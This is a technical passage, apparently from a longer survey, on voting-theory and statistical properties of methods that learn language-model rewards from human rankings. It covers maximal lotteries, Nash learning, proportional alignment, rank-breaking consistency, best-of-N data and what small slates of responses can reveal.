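The maximal lotteries rule comes from a two-player game. Each player chooses a probability distribution over the responses and draws one response from it. A player's payoff is the number of annotators who prefer that player's response minus the number who prefer the opponent's. A maximal lottery is a distribution that no opponent can beat on average.

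In the example, let $d$, $e$ and $f$ be the probabilities of the three responses. The margins are 8 for D over E, 10 for E over F, and 2 for F over D. The lottery has to break even against an opponent who always plays D, always plays E or always plays F:

$$-8e + 2f = 0, \qquad 8d - 10f = 0, \qquad -2d + 10e = 0.$$

The solution is 50% for D, 10% for E and 40% for F. Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

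This produces some odd results. F gets 40% despite having the lowest Borda total, because it is the only response that beats D. Ranking D lower can also make it more likely to be chosen. If one of the annotators who reported FDE changes to FED, D's margin over E falls to 6 and D's probability rises to 56%, with 11% for E and 33% for F.

Nash learning from human feedback, introduced by researchers at Google DeepMind, trains a language model towards this lottery. The developer first trains a model that takes two responses and predicts how likely an annotator is to prefer the first. No single reward has to explain all the predictions, so they can contain cycles. The policy $\pi$ then learns by playing against versions of itself, with the objective

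$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that annotators prefer a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. In practice a penalty also keeps both players near a reference model. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that without the penalty, the solution for each prompt is a maximal lottery. Gölz and colleagues have also proved that it has the best possible worst-case distortion when annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry model.

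Lotteries don't generally protect minorities. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that if no contest is tied, the game has a solution with only one response if and only if there is a Condorcet winner. In the running example, the lottery therefore gives C a probability of 100%, even though C wins two contests by only 13–12.

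### Giving each group a share

If slightly more than half of a population prefers one of two answers, standard RLHF and Nash learning, when trained without a penalty, both always give that answer, so a tiny shift in opinion would switch the model completely to the other one. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this unfair and unstable. It proposes population-proportional alignment, in which each response's probability should reflect the share of annotators who rank it first.

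The purest version, which voting theory calls a random dictatorship, draws one annotator at random and returns that person's favourite. In the running example, it returns A 40% of the time, B 36% and C 24%. The softmax of the best-versus-rest rewards gives the same probabilities, so a policy that matched it would be proportional. The plurality winner comes to dominate only when later training favours the highest reward more strongly.

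First-place shares are not recoverable from pairwise data, because different sets of rankings can produce the same win rates. But the data do set an upper limit. Everyone who ranks A first prefers it to every rival, so A's first-place share can't exceed its worst head-to-head result:

$$u_i = \min_{j \neq i} p_{ij}.$$

Kim and colleagues make each response's probability proportional to this limit. For A, B and C the limits are 0.40, 0.48 and 0.52, which add up to 1.40, so the probabilities are 29%, 34% and 37%. Every response is guaranteed at least 1/1.40, or 71%, of its first-place share, and A gets exactly 71%.

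A proportional rule can't also be Condorcet-consistent, because Condorcet consistency requires giving C all the probability and proportionality requires giving A some. Kim and colleagues therefore add an adjustable parameter, $\gamma$, and make each response's probability proportional to $u_i e^{\gamma u_i}$. At $\gamma = 10$, C's probability in the running example rises to 54% and A's falls to 13%. In the limit as $\gamma$ grows, the method always chooses the response whose worst head-to-head result is best, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one.

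One test used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films to measure how often people preferred each method's chosen film to a random one. Standard RLHF scored 78% and Nash learning 77%, but both gave some groups' favourites zero probability. The proportional method scored 60% and gave every film a probability equal to at least 49% of the share of people who ranked it first. Raising the method's adjustable parameter eventually gave the same results as RLHF. A fine-tuned language model with 3 billion parameters showed the same trade-off on questions about favourite colours. The effect was weaker on more realistic prompts, partly because the test relied on another language model's estimates of which group each response suited.

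Proportionality seems most attractive for matters of taste. If 40% of annotators prefer an answer that contains a false claim, few developers would want the model to give that answer 40% of the time. The method also counts only first choices, so in the running example it would return A fairly often even though 13 of the 25 annotators rank it last.

### The case for staying with Borda

Someone who accepts that the voting rule is a value choice could still choose the Borda count because it rewards broad acceptability. It gives full weight to the size of B's win over A, which majority rules ignore or discount. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) criticizes standard reward training but credits the Borda count with strong guarantees, including respect for unanimity, though not pairwise majority consistency.

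Cycles may also be too rare to justify a more complicated method. If a Condorcet winner almost always exists, the maximal lottery almost always returns it, and a developer could use majority labels and an ordinary reward model instead.

Liu and colleagues argue that cycles are common. When they drew the shares of the six possible rankings of three responses at random, about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. They also prove that the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% as the number of responses grows. This holds if all rankings are equally likely, or if three or more labelers draw their rankings from a Plackett-Luce model with bounded weights.

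The second result is weaker than it sounds, because more labelers would remove the cycles. In a Plackett-Luce population, most people prefer the higher-weight response in any pair, so the population as a whole has no cycles. Cycles appear in the sample because the number of labelers stays fixed as the number of responses grows, and some of the majorities are wrong by chance.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) also gives little evidence about how often annotators' rankings form cycles. It found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models, but its voters were measurements such as accuracy, running time and output length, and it searched many combinations of three measurements for a cycle. Annotators who judge the same qualities probably agree more than accuracy and running time do.

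Even if cycles are rare, the choice of rule still matters. The running example has no cycle, yet the Borda winner loses to C.

### Which properties conflict

The table compares the rules on the running example and on four properties. The fourth is that adding an exact copy of a response doesn't change the chance of any kind of response.

| Rule | 25 annotators | Always picks a Condorcet winner | Moving a response up never hurts it | Gives every first choice a share | Exact copies change nothing |
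|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A | No | Yes | No | No |
| Borda | B | No | Yes | No | No |
| Copeland | C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kemeny | C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Maximal lottery | C | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Random annotator's favourite | A 40%, B 36%, C 24% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues' rule | A 29%, B 34%, C 37% | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Copies affect the majority rules only when there are cycles. In the example with D, E and F, adding a copy of E gives D a second victory, so D wins what was a three-way Copeland tie. Adding five copies of D makes F the Kemeny winner, because ranking D first would then override six narrow majorities instead of one. Copies affect Kim and colleagues' rule even when there are only two options. If 60% of annotators prefer X to Y, adding a copy of X raises the combined probability of the two versions from 60% to 71%. Exact copies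 do not distort maximal lotteries, but Halpern and colleagues warn that near-duplicates can, however similar they are.

Arrow's theorem describes the best-known conflict, and *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies it to RLHF. Suppose a rule combines annotators' rankings of three or more responses into one collective order, whatever those rankings are. Suppose also that it places one response above another whenever every annotator does, and that its order of any two responses depends only on how the annotators rank those two. Kenneth Arrow proved that such a rule must always copy the same annotator's ranking. Voting theorists call the last condition independence of irrelevant alternatives, though it differs from Luce's assumption of the same name.

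All the rules in the table that return a single winner violate this independence condition. The theorem doesn't apply to lotteries because they don't return an order, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues report that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule to satisfy a version of Arrow's main conditions. But under maximal lotteries, a response can rise after being ranked lower, as D did.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* also applies Amartya Sen's theorem on individual rights. If a voting rule accepts every combination of rankings and respects unanimity, it can't give two people each the final say over even one pair of outcomes. A developer who wants to let users overrule the group on personal matters, such as how bluntly the model speaks to them, may therefore have to accept some results when everyone prefers an alternative.

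## If annotators share one standard, which methods recover it

The 25 annotators in the running example may want different things. Suppose instead that annotators share the same true rewards and their rankings differ only because of random error, as the Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models assume. A good loss should then recover those rewards. Statisticians call a method consistent if its estimates approach the true values as the data grow, provided the assumed model is correct.

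Take three new responses, U, V and W, with strengths (exponentiated rewards) of 4, 2 and 1. Under the Plackett-Luce model, 105 annotators would on average report these rankings:

| Ranking | UVW | UWV | VUW | VWU | WUV | WVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 40 | 20 | 24 | 6 | 10 | 5 |

U gets 60 first places, has the highest Borda total and wins both of its head-to-head contests, so plurality, the Borda count and Condorcet's test all pick it. With enough annotators, the voting rules behind the losses give the same result. A loss can still misestimate the gaps between rewards or need far more data than another loss.

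### Which pairs are safe to keep

Rank breaking means extracting pairwise comparisons from a ranking and treating them as independent. The all-pairs objective keeps every pair, but a developer could keep only some. In *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues worked out which selections give consistent estimates under Plackett-Luce. They wanted a faster way to fit the model, because each step of the standard algorithm took time proportional to the cube of the number of alternatives.

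Their method solves a set of balance equations instead of minimizing a loss. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of retained comparisons in which response $i$ beats response $j$, it looks for strengths $\gamma$ such that, for every $i$,

$$\sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij}\,\gamma_j = \gamma_i \sum_{j \neq i} n_{ji}.$$

They prove that the method is consistent exactly when the retained comparisons show the right odds for every two responses, namely $\gamma_i/\gamma_j$. The 105 rankings give these odds:

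| | True odds | Best-versus-rest | All pairs | Adjacent places | Best-versus-worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U over V | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.72 | 3.33 |
| V over W | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.84 | 2.40 |
| U over W | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.75 | 8 |

Best-versus-rest and all pairs are both consistent. Adjacent pairs (first against second, second against third) understate every gap in strength, even though they imply the remaining comparison. Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove that adjacent pairs are consistent only if all the alternatives are equally strong.

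In the paper's simulations with ten alternatives and up to 1,000 rankings, using all pairs gave about the same squared error as running the standard algorithm until it converged. Using only adjacent pairs gave a larger error. The simulations also tested using only the pairs that involve one of the top k places. With 100 rankings, each increase in k up to seven reduced the error significantly.

Some selections work and others don't because of how the Plackett-Luce model builds a ranking. The annotator picks responses one at a time, and each pick beats everything still on the list. The odds of picking U rather than W are 4 to 1 whatever else is there. The comparison stays unbiased if the developer keeps it no matter where the loser ends up, but using best-versus-worst pairs keeps it only when the loser comes last. When U comes first, W comes last two-thirds of the time (40 out of 60), but when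 W comes first, U comes last only a third of the time (5 out of 15). The selection therefore discards a larger fraction of W's wins than of U's, which doubles the odds to 8 to 1.

*Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) states the general condition. A developer who compares a response with any lower-ranked response must compare it with every lower-ranked response and weight those comparisons equally. Different ranks can have different weights, so a developer may count first choices double or ignore the order of responses below third place.

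Reward training uses a logistic loss rather than balance equations, but the same condition applies. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (Zhao and Xia, 2018) proves that the condition is necessary and sufficient for the pairwise log loss to be consistent. The proof removes acceptable groups of pairs from a supposed counterexample until only the best-versus-worst pair remains, then shows that this pair alone is inconsistent.

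### How best-versus-worst pairs distort the rewards

The best-versus-worst case matters because, as Tang and Feng observed, academic projects often keep only the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. With three responses the bias has a simple form. Let $s_i$ be the probability that response $i$ comes first, which under Plackett-Luce is its share of the total strength. Working through the six rankings shows that the fitted strengths are proportional to

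$$\frac{s_i}{1 - s_i},$$

the odds that the response comes first. For U, V and W these are 4/3, 2/5 and 1/6, or 8 : 2.4 : 1 instead of 4 : 2 : 1.

The order is right, but the reward gap between U and W is 2.08 instead of 1.39, and more data will not correct the error. A policy trained on these rewards would favour U more strongly than the annotators' choices justify, as if the developer had weakened the penalty that keeps the policy near the reference model. Raising β cannot fully correct this, because the gap between U and V is 74% too large, while the gap between V and W is only 26% too large.

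Adjacent pairs produce errors in the opposite direction. In a ranking of three, every pair is either adjacent or first and last. U beats W 44–16 when they are adjacent and 40–5 when they are first and last, for a total of 84–21, or exactly 4 to 1.

These results depend on how the annotators' errors are distributed. Plackett-Luce assumes Gumbel-distributed errors. Zhao and Xia prove that if the errors are normally distributed, only weighting all pairs equally is consistent, and the loss must then use the matching normal curve instead of the logistic function. Using all pairs keeps every comparison, so the odds in the data match the true pairwise odds. Best-versus-rest pairs include a comparison only when one of the two responses came first. This selection doesn't change the odds under Luce's independence assumption, but normal errors violate that assumption.

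This favours the all-pairs objective, since nobody knows the exact shape of annotators' errors. Assuming the wrong shape mainly risks distorting the estimated gaps between responses. If errors have the same distribution for every response and everyone ranks the same set of responses, a better response still gets more first places and more pairwise wins on average, so both objectives order the responses correctly.

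### Incomplete rankings

Annotators often report less than a full ranking. InstructGPT's labelers could declare ties, for instance, and some interfaces might ask only for the worst response. Khetan and Oh warn that extracting every comparison such a report implies and weighting them all equally can produce inconsistent estimates.

Suppose the 105 annotators each mark only the worst of the three responses. Each report implies the other two are better. W comes last 64 times, V 30 times and U 11 times, so the extracted pairs put the odds of U over W at 64 to 11, or 5.8 to 1. Each report compares first place with third but not first with second, which violates the condition.

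Khetan and Oh therefore keep only the choices that a partial ranking fully reveals. They find each response that is ranked clearly above or below every other response, and compare it with everything below it. If an annotator puts one response first, cannot separate the next three, and then ranks two more, this ranking implies 12 comparisons. Only six are safe to use, five from the first place and one from the fifth. Skipping only the tied pairs, as InstructGPT did, would keep all 12. However, their theory assumes that the developer decides in advance which places the annotator must report, while InstructGPT's labelers chose their own ties.

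Consistency leaves the weight of each place open, so Khetan and Oh choose the weights for accuracy. A response in place $p$ on a slate of K produces K−p comparisons, and each gets a weight of

$$\frac{1}{K-p}.$$

Without this correction, the first choice on a slate of nine counts eight times and the eighth counts once, although the annotator made one choice in each case. The correction gives every choice the same total weight, as in the full-ranking loss.

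In simulations with 1,024 items, annotators ranked only the top few in each slate of 128. The weighted pairs matched the accuracy of the full Plackett-Luce likelihood, and equally weighted pairs did worse. In another test, annotators reported eight random places. The weighted method's error kept falling in proportion to the number of rankings, while a method that used randomly selected pairs was inconsistent.

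For some partial rankings, the only practical option is to break them into pairs. If an annotator reports which response is in tenth place and which nine are above it, but not the order of those nine, the exact likelihood is a sum over 362,880 possible orders. Breaking the report into pairs avoids this sum, but Khetan and Oh's bounds suggest that it can make the squared error up to about ten times as large.

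### How many rankings each loss needs

Zhu and colleagues compared the full-ranking and all-pairs losses on data that follow Plackett-Luce. They assumed that the reward is a linear function of known features, roughly as if a developer trained only the last layer of the reward model. They show that the estimates from both losses converge to the true rewards, and that with enough data the full-ranking estimates have lower variance. Statistical theory predicts this lower variance because the full-ranking loss uses the true likelihood of the data.

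Zhu and colleagues ran simulations with three random features, slates of four or nine and between 10 and 500 rankings. As the number of rankings grew, the full-ranking loss had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger for slates of nine. Their guarantees for limited data seem better for the all-pairs loss, because the upper bound on the error grows with K² for the full-ranking loss but doesn't grow with K for the all-pairs loss. But an upper bound only limits how large the error can be. Zhu and colleagues think the dependence on K probably comes from a loose proof, and the simulations support this.

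When the true rewards are equal, the size of the advantage is easy to calculate. The variance of the fitted reward is proportional to the variance of the credit that a response gets from one ranking, divided by the square of how fast the average credit falls as the reward rises. For slates of three:

- Under the all-pairs loss, the credits for first, second and last place are 1, 0 and −1. Their variance is 2/3 and the rate is 1/2, which gives 2.67.
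- Under the full-ranking loss, the credits are 2/3, 1/6 and −5/6. The variance and the rate are both 7/18, which gives 2.57.
- Under the best-versus-rest loss, the credits are 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3. The variance and the rate are both 2/9, which gives 4.5.

The all-pairs loss therefore needs about 4% more rankings than the full-ranking loss to reach the same precision, and the best-versus-rest loss needs 75% more. The same calculation for longer slates gives:

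| Slate size | Full-ranking | All pairs, Khetan and Oh's weights | All pairs, equal weights | Best-versus-rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 2.56 |
| 9 | 1 | 1.03 | 1.14 | 6.94 |

So if the rewards are close together, InstructGPT lost little information by using pairs. Best-versus-rest loses much more. For a slate of nine, it takes 8 comparisons, while a full ranking takes up to 19, but the full ranking still gives almost three times as much information per comparison.

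The results change when rewards are far apart. Zhao and Xia simulated rankings of ten alternatives whose true rewards ranged from 0 to 5, and Khetan and Oh's method was less accurate than a fast algorithm for fitting the full Plackett-Luce model. Giving more weight to pairs with similar estimated rewards reduced the difference in accuracy but took more computing time.

*Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (Hajek, Oh and Xu, 2014) proves a more favorable result for both losses when data is limited. If annotators rank random slates, the full-ranking and all-pairs losses both come within a logarithmic factor of the best possible accuracy. So does splitting each slate into pairs that share no response, which makes the comparisons independent. But these guarantees ignore constant factors, which affect how much data a developer needs. By the calculation above, splitting slates of four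 into two separate pairs would require 1.9 times as many slates as using the full rankings.

### What a longer ranking adds

Showing annotators more responses helps much less if they report only their favourite. With equal rewards, the total information in one first choice is proportional to

$$1 - \frac{1}{K},$$

while a full ranking provides

$$K - \Big(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1K\Big).$$

When slates grow from two responses to nine, the figure for first choices rises from 0.5 to 0.89, and the figure for full rankings rises from 0.5 to 6.17. However large the slate, a first choice never provides more than twice the information of a pairwise comparison.

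Results from online learning, where an algorithm decides what to show next, are consistent with this. *Combinatorial Bandits with Relative Feedback* (2019) finds that the best achievable performance does not depend on the maximum slate size but improves as people report more of the top places. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) finds that, in a driving simulation and a lunar-landing game, learning from rankings was faster than learning from the preferred option alone, and rankings of three options worked as well as choices from five.

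Until recently, the theory for reward learning did not show this benefit. According to Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, earlier guarantees, including Zhu and colleagues', stayed the same or got worse as rankings got longer. Their own algorithm picks the slates about which it is most uncertain on average. After $T$ slates of size K, with $d$ features, the gap between the learned policy and the best one is at most about

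$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{TK}},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Making the slates four times as long therefore halves the bound. They also prove that no algorithm can do better than about $d/(K\sqrt{T})$ in the worst case, so there is still a factor of √K between what they can guarantee and what might be possible.

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) reports that Lee and colleagues got better results, with less computation, by breaking the rankings into pairs than by using the full-ranking loss. The full-ranking loss is more efficient in theory, but this advantage assumes that the model is right and that training finds the minimum.

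A consistent reward estimate does not guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues give an example with four responses in which always picking the one with the highest estimated reward earns, on average, at least 0.1 less than the best policy, however many comparisons the developer collects. Some responses rarely appear in the data, so the policy can pick one whose estimated reward is too high by chance. Subtracting a margin for uncertainty from each estimate fixes the problem. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model helps for a similar reason.

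### Training on the best of N

The choice of slate matters even when annotators make no errors. Developers often build preference pairs by sampling N responses from a model, having a judge pick the best as the "chosen" response, and pairing it with a "rejected" one, either the worst or a random one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) examines what reward the Bradley-Terry loss learns from these pairs. The paper assumes that every response has one true reward and that the judge always identifies the best response, so its results do not cover people who want different things.

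The simplest case is one where the rejected response is a separate random draw from the same model. Let $F$ be the share of the model's responses that are no better than $y$, counting $y$ itself, and $F_-$ the share that are strictly worse. If no two responses have equal true rewards, the learned reward is

$$r(x, y) = \log \frac{F^N - F_-^N}{F - F_-} + \text{constant}.$$

This is the log of the ratio between how often the response appears as the best of N and how often it appears as a random draw. If each response is rare, as with long texts, the log ratio is approximately $(N-1)\log F$. The quantity $F^{N-1}$ is also the weight that a response receives on random slates in the section on first choices.

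The reward puts the responses in the right order, but the gaps depend on N and on the model that generated the responses. The reward gap between a response better than 90% of the model's output and one better than 50% is about 0.59 for N = 2, 1.76 for N = 4 and 8.8 for N = 16. These gaps would be the same whether the first response was slightly or vastly better than the second.

If the rejected response is the worst of a separate sample of N, the reward is approximately

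$$(N-1)\log\frac{F}{1-F},$$

and the gap for N = 4 grows to 6.6. Best-versus-worst pairs still recover the correct order. Their inconsistency under Plackett-Luce was about the gaps, and an error-free judge reveals nothing about the true gaps anyway.

In practice, both responses come from the same slate, so the better one wins every time and the loss has no finite minimum. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the rewards are kept within a fixed bound, they approach the formulas above as N grows. The difference shrinks in proportion to 1/(N−1) when the rejected response is picked at random, and exponentially when it is the worst in the slate.

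A larger N widens the margins (the reward gaps the model has to learn), so an estimation error is less likely to put two responses in the wrong order. But it reduces what Pukdee and colleagues call connectivity, a measure of how well the training comparisons cover the comparisons that matter later. As N grows, the chosen responses all come from the top of the range. If the rejected response is always the worst one, nearly every comparison is between an excellent response and a terrible one. Two reward models can then agree on all the training data and still disagree about two mediocre responses.

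Pukdee and colleagues advise using large slates (many responses per comparison, or a large N) when labels are scarce and small ones when labels are plentiful. On synthetic data, larger slates worked better with few comparisons. From 8,192 comparisons onwards, N = 2 did at least as well as any larger N, and with 131,072 it beat N = 8 by up to 10%. In a more realistic test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, and an existing reward model supplied the true rewards. Training on 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 was as accurate as training on 8,192 with N = 2, although it required generating twice as many responses. The smaller slates caught up as the data grew but never overtook the larger ones. The researchers suggest that coverage may matter less in this test because the test comparisons were not spread evenly over all responses.

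Developers can also change which responses they sample. The margin between two responses grows with the share of the model's output that falls between them in quality. This suggests including many mediocre responses in safety training, since they lie between harmful and acceptable ones. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of responses with harmlessness labels, adding low-scoring responses improved accuracy, but adding high-scoring ones reduced it substantially.

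### Whether lower ranks are less reliable

The efficiency calculations assume that annotators are equally careful at every rank. If they aren't, using the lower ranks can introduce a bias that more data will not remove.

Suppose 105 annotators choose their favourite among U, V and W as the Plackett-Luce model predicts, then order the other two by tossing a coin. The best-versus-rest loss still recovers strengths of 4, 2 and 1 for U, V and W. But in the full set of pairs, U beats W only 75–30, which is 2.5 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. The pairwise results still put the responses in the right order, but they understate the gaps between them. A milder version of this seems plausible whenever annotators lose interest partway down the list.

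The evidence that lower places are noisier is mostly indirect. Zhu and colleagues analyze only short slates because people struggle to compare many items at once, and they cite a recommendation to use no more than seven. Some of InstructGPT's slates had nine. The survey of academic venues and Tang and Feng's results with the top two of five responses, both described earlier, also suggest more noise in lower places, though Tang and Feng's loss changes in other ways with the number of places.

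Real rankings depart from the Plackett-Luce model. Azari Soufiani and colleagues used a dataset in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. They treated the full-likelihood fit to all 5,000 rankings as the truth, and tested how closely each method approached it on random samples. The full likelihood came closest, all pairs did worse, and adjacent pairs did not converge. This comparison favours the full likelihood, because its own fit served as the truth. But the full likelihood and all pairs should agree on large samples if the model holds, so the gap between them is some evidence against it. Azari Soufiani and colleagues conclude that the model fits the sushi data poorly. Carelessness in the lower ranks could cause the poor fit, but so could differences in taste.

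Language model annotators do not get tired, but long lists may still be harder for them to rank. Katkuri and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna rank three, four or five images of a simulated robot by how close it was to finishing a task. A longer list is more likely to include images that look almost the same, so they did not assume that longer rankings would be better. In each of three tasks, at least one ranking length did about as well as the pairwise methods or better. This result is little evidence of reliability at each rank, and picking the best of three lengths favors the rankings over methods that can only use pairs.

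A developer who has full rankings can check whether annotators are equally careful with each choice. Under Plackett-Luce, the comparisons from any single place in the ranking are enough to give a consistent estimate of the rewards. So the developer can fit one set of rewards to the first choices and another to the second choices, comparing each choice with the responses ranked below it. If the second set has the same order but smaller gaps, annotators are probably less careful with their second choice.

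In the running example, the two sets contradict each other. The first choices put A ahead, 10 to 9 to 6. Among the second choices, A loses 6–0 to B and 7–2 to C. If the six annotators who ranked C first had tossed coins for second place, the chance of all six picking B over A would have been less than 2%, so carelessness alone is a poor explanation for their rankings.

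## What information each method discards

If annotators share one standard, a suitable loss can use only part of each ranking and still recover the true rewards, given more data. But if they want different things, some of the information a method discards cannot be recovered, however many annotators the developer hires. This can happen when a loss reduces rankings to first choices or pairwise results, when training merges all the annotators into one reward per response, and when annotators rank responses without saying how strongly they prefer one to another.

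### First choices and pairwise tallies

The all-pairs loss discards how many annotators ranked each response first. Suppose two annotators report ABC and CBA. Every head-to-head contest is a 1–1 tie, so the loss gives the three responses equal rewards. The ties and rewards would be the same if the annotators had reported BAC and CAB, even though the first places would then go to B and C instead of A and C.

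This difference affects the other two losses in opposite ways. When the rankings are ABC and CBA, the best-versus-rest loss pushes B's reward down without limit because nobody ranks B first. The full-ranking loss gives B the highest reward, about 0.35 above the others, because nobody ranks B last.

The running example has the same ambiguity. A very different group of 25 annotators could have produced the same pairwise results:

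| Ranking | Running example | Alternative group |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 3 | 0 |
| ACB | 7 | 0 |
| BAC | 2 | 12 |
| BCA | 7 | 0 |
| CAB | 0 | 10 |
| CBA | 6 | 3 |

In the running example, A divides people, with 10 of the 25 annotators ranking it first and 13 ranking it last. In the alternative group, nobody ranks A first and 22 of the 25 annotators rank it second. In both groups B beats A 15–10 and C beats each rival 13–12, so the all-pairs loss produces the same rewards. A developer might want to offer a divisive response only to the people who like it, but can't tell from the pairwise totals whether A is divisive.

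First-place counts can likewise leave the pairwise results open. Suppose a developer knows only that A, B and C have 10, 9 and 6 first places. The contest between A and B then depends on the six annotators who rank C first, and could end anywhere from 16–9 for A to 15–10 for B. Similarly, the nine who rank B first decide between A and C, and the ten who rank A first decide between B and C. These groups don't overlap, so all eight combinations of majority results are possible, including the two in which the majorities form a cycle.

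The loss can be measured in bits. A ranking of K responses is one of K! possible orders, so it can carry up to $\log_2 K!$ bits, while a first choice can carry at most $\log_2 K$. For four responses that is 4.6 bits against 2, and for nine it is 18.5 against 3.2. Splitting one ranking into pairs loses no information, because the pairs determine the ranking, but information is lost when pairs from different annotators are added up.

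Bits are a poor measure of harm, though, because they count every distinction equally. Of the 18.5 bits in a ranking of nine, 12.3 describe the order of the seven lowest responses, which a trained model should rarely produce. An annotator who tosses a coin for the last two places adds a full bit of noise. Recording whether each of the six annotators who rank C first prefers A or B takes only six bits, but in the running example those preferences turn A's 10–9 lead over B into a 15–10 defeat.

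### What small slates cannot show

We have assumed so far that every annotator ranks every response. In practice, annotators see only a few of the huge number of responses a language model could write. In *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes*, Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz (2024) studied what can be determined with a voting rule under this restriction. Their work was motivated by opinion platforms such as Polis, which show each user only some of the statements others have submitted.

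In their model, each member of a population has a ranking of all m candidates. An algorithm can choose any slate of at most t candidates, where t is smaller than m, and receives the exact share of the population that would report each order of that slate. This is more information than any real dataset provides. Even so, they prove that no algorithm can guarantee finding the plurality winner with a probability above 1/m, the same as picking a candidate at random.

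In the running example, where three responses are compared two at a time, the pairwise results don't determine which response has the most first places. They fit a population in which A leads with 10 first places against 9 and 6 for the others, another in which B leads with 12, and a third in which C leads with 13. A method that receives only pairwise results must behave the same way in all three cases, so in at least one of them its chance of picking the response with the most first places is no more than 1/3.

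Longer slates don't reveal first-place counts unless they contain every response. Suppose eight annotators rank four responses: one each reports ABCD, ABDC, CDAB and DCAB, two report CBAD, and two report DBAC. A has two first places and B has none. Swapping A and B on every list gives B two first places and A none, yet every slate of three would produce the same reports. This is because A and B are always next to each other, and A is above B only when an even number of responses rank above them both. A slate that omits C or D doesn't show whether that number is even, and a slate that omits A or B doesn't show which of those two is higher. The construction works for any number of responses, and for three it produces the pair of profiles at the start of this section.

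Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz also work out exactly which positional scoring rules are possible with slates of size t. For each place $k$ on the slate, let

$$\alpha_j^{(k)} = \binom{j-1}{k-1}\binom{m-j}{t-k}$$

be the number of slates on which the response that an annotator ranks $j$th overall would come $k$th. The case $k = 1$ is the random-slate formula from the section on first choices, before scaling. An algorithm can find the winner of a scoring rule if the rule's points are a weighted sum of these t lists. For any other scoring rule, it again can't guarantee more than a 1/m chance.

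Each list is a polynomial in $j$ of degree t−1, and together the lists generate every polynomial of that degree or lower. With slates of two, the points must therefore lie on a straight line, as they do in the Borda count. Slates of three also allow quadratic curves, and slates of four also allow cubic ones. Plurality gives 1 point to first place and 0 to the other m−1 places, which requires a polynomial of degree m−1 and therefore a slate of all m responses.

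For example, with four responses and slates of three, if first place earns 1 point and last place earns 0, second place must earn exactly 1/3 of a point more than third. The points (1, 2/3, 1/3, 0) and (1, 1/3, 0, 0) meet this requirement, but plurality and giving one point to each annotator's top two do not.

A developer who shows annotators four responses at a time therefore can't in general learn which of all possible responses the most people would rank first. A better loss function or more annotators would not change this. Nor can the developer in general find the winner under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first places. The Borda, Copeland and Kemeny rules need only pairwise results, so small sets of responses are enough, but some rules require many more sets than others. Always finding the Borda winner among 100 responses can require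 the population's preferences on all 4,950 pairs. Finding a Condorcet winner, if there is one, takes fewer than 200 pairs.

These are worst-case results that allow the population to have any preferences. If annotators followed a single Plackett-Luce model, pairwise results would also determine each response's first-place share. Leaving one response out of each slate may also lose very little information. When the construction above is extended to ten responses and slates of nine, the hidden difference between A and B is only 1/256 of the first places. Slates of four from thousands of possible responses leave much more room for error.

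### Indifference and even splits

Suppose half of the annotators strongly prefer blunt answers and half strongly prefer gentle ones. A blunt answer would win 50% of its comparisons with a gentle one, the same as if nobody cared about tone and everyone chose at random. A reward model that gives each response a single number would give the two answers equal rewards in both cases, so the rewards don't show whether annotators disagreed or were indifferent.

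The difference matters if a developer cares about more than the average. In their survey of alignment and social choice, Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to every annotator with one worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but a developer who wants to avoid serving anyone badly would choose the first. So would a developer who maximizes Nash welfare, which is the product of people's utilities rather than their sum.

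A single comparison from each annotator can't distinguish a population that doesn't care about tone from one split between strong preferences, but a second comparison from the same person can help. Suppose each annotator sees two prompts, each with a blunt and a gentle answer. If nobody cares about tone, about half of the annotators will choose one blunt and one gentle answer. If the population is split, almost everyone will choose the same tone twice. Halpern and colleagues report that under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the whole distribution of preference types, and that having annotators choose the best of three responses can achieve something similar. The developer has to record who made each comparison, and a model that assigns one reward per response will still average the types together.

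### When rankings can identify subgroups

One way to keep the types separate is to fit a mixture of Plackett-Luce models, one per subgroup, as *MoPLEx* does. This can recover the subgroups only if different mixtures would produce different data, a property that statisticians call identifiability. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, work out how much annotators must report. Suppose they rank their top $l_1$ responses out of all the alternatives, and also rank slates of $l_2$ responses. A mixture of $k$ groups is not identifiable if

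$$l_1 + l_2 \le 2k - 1,$$

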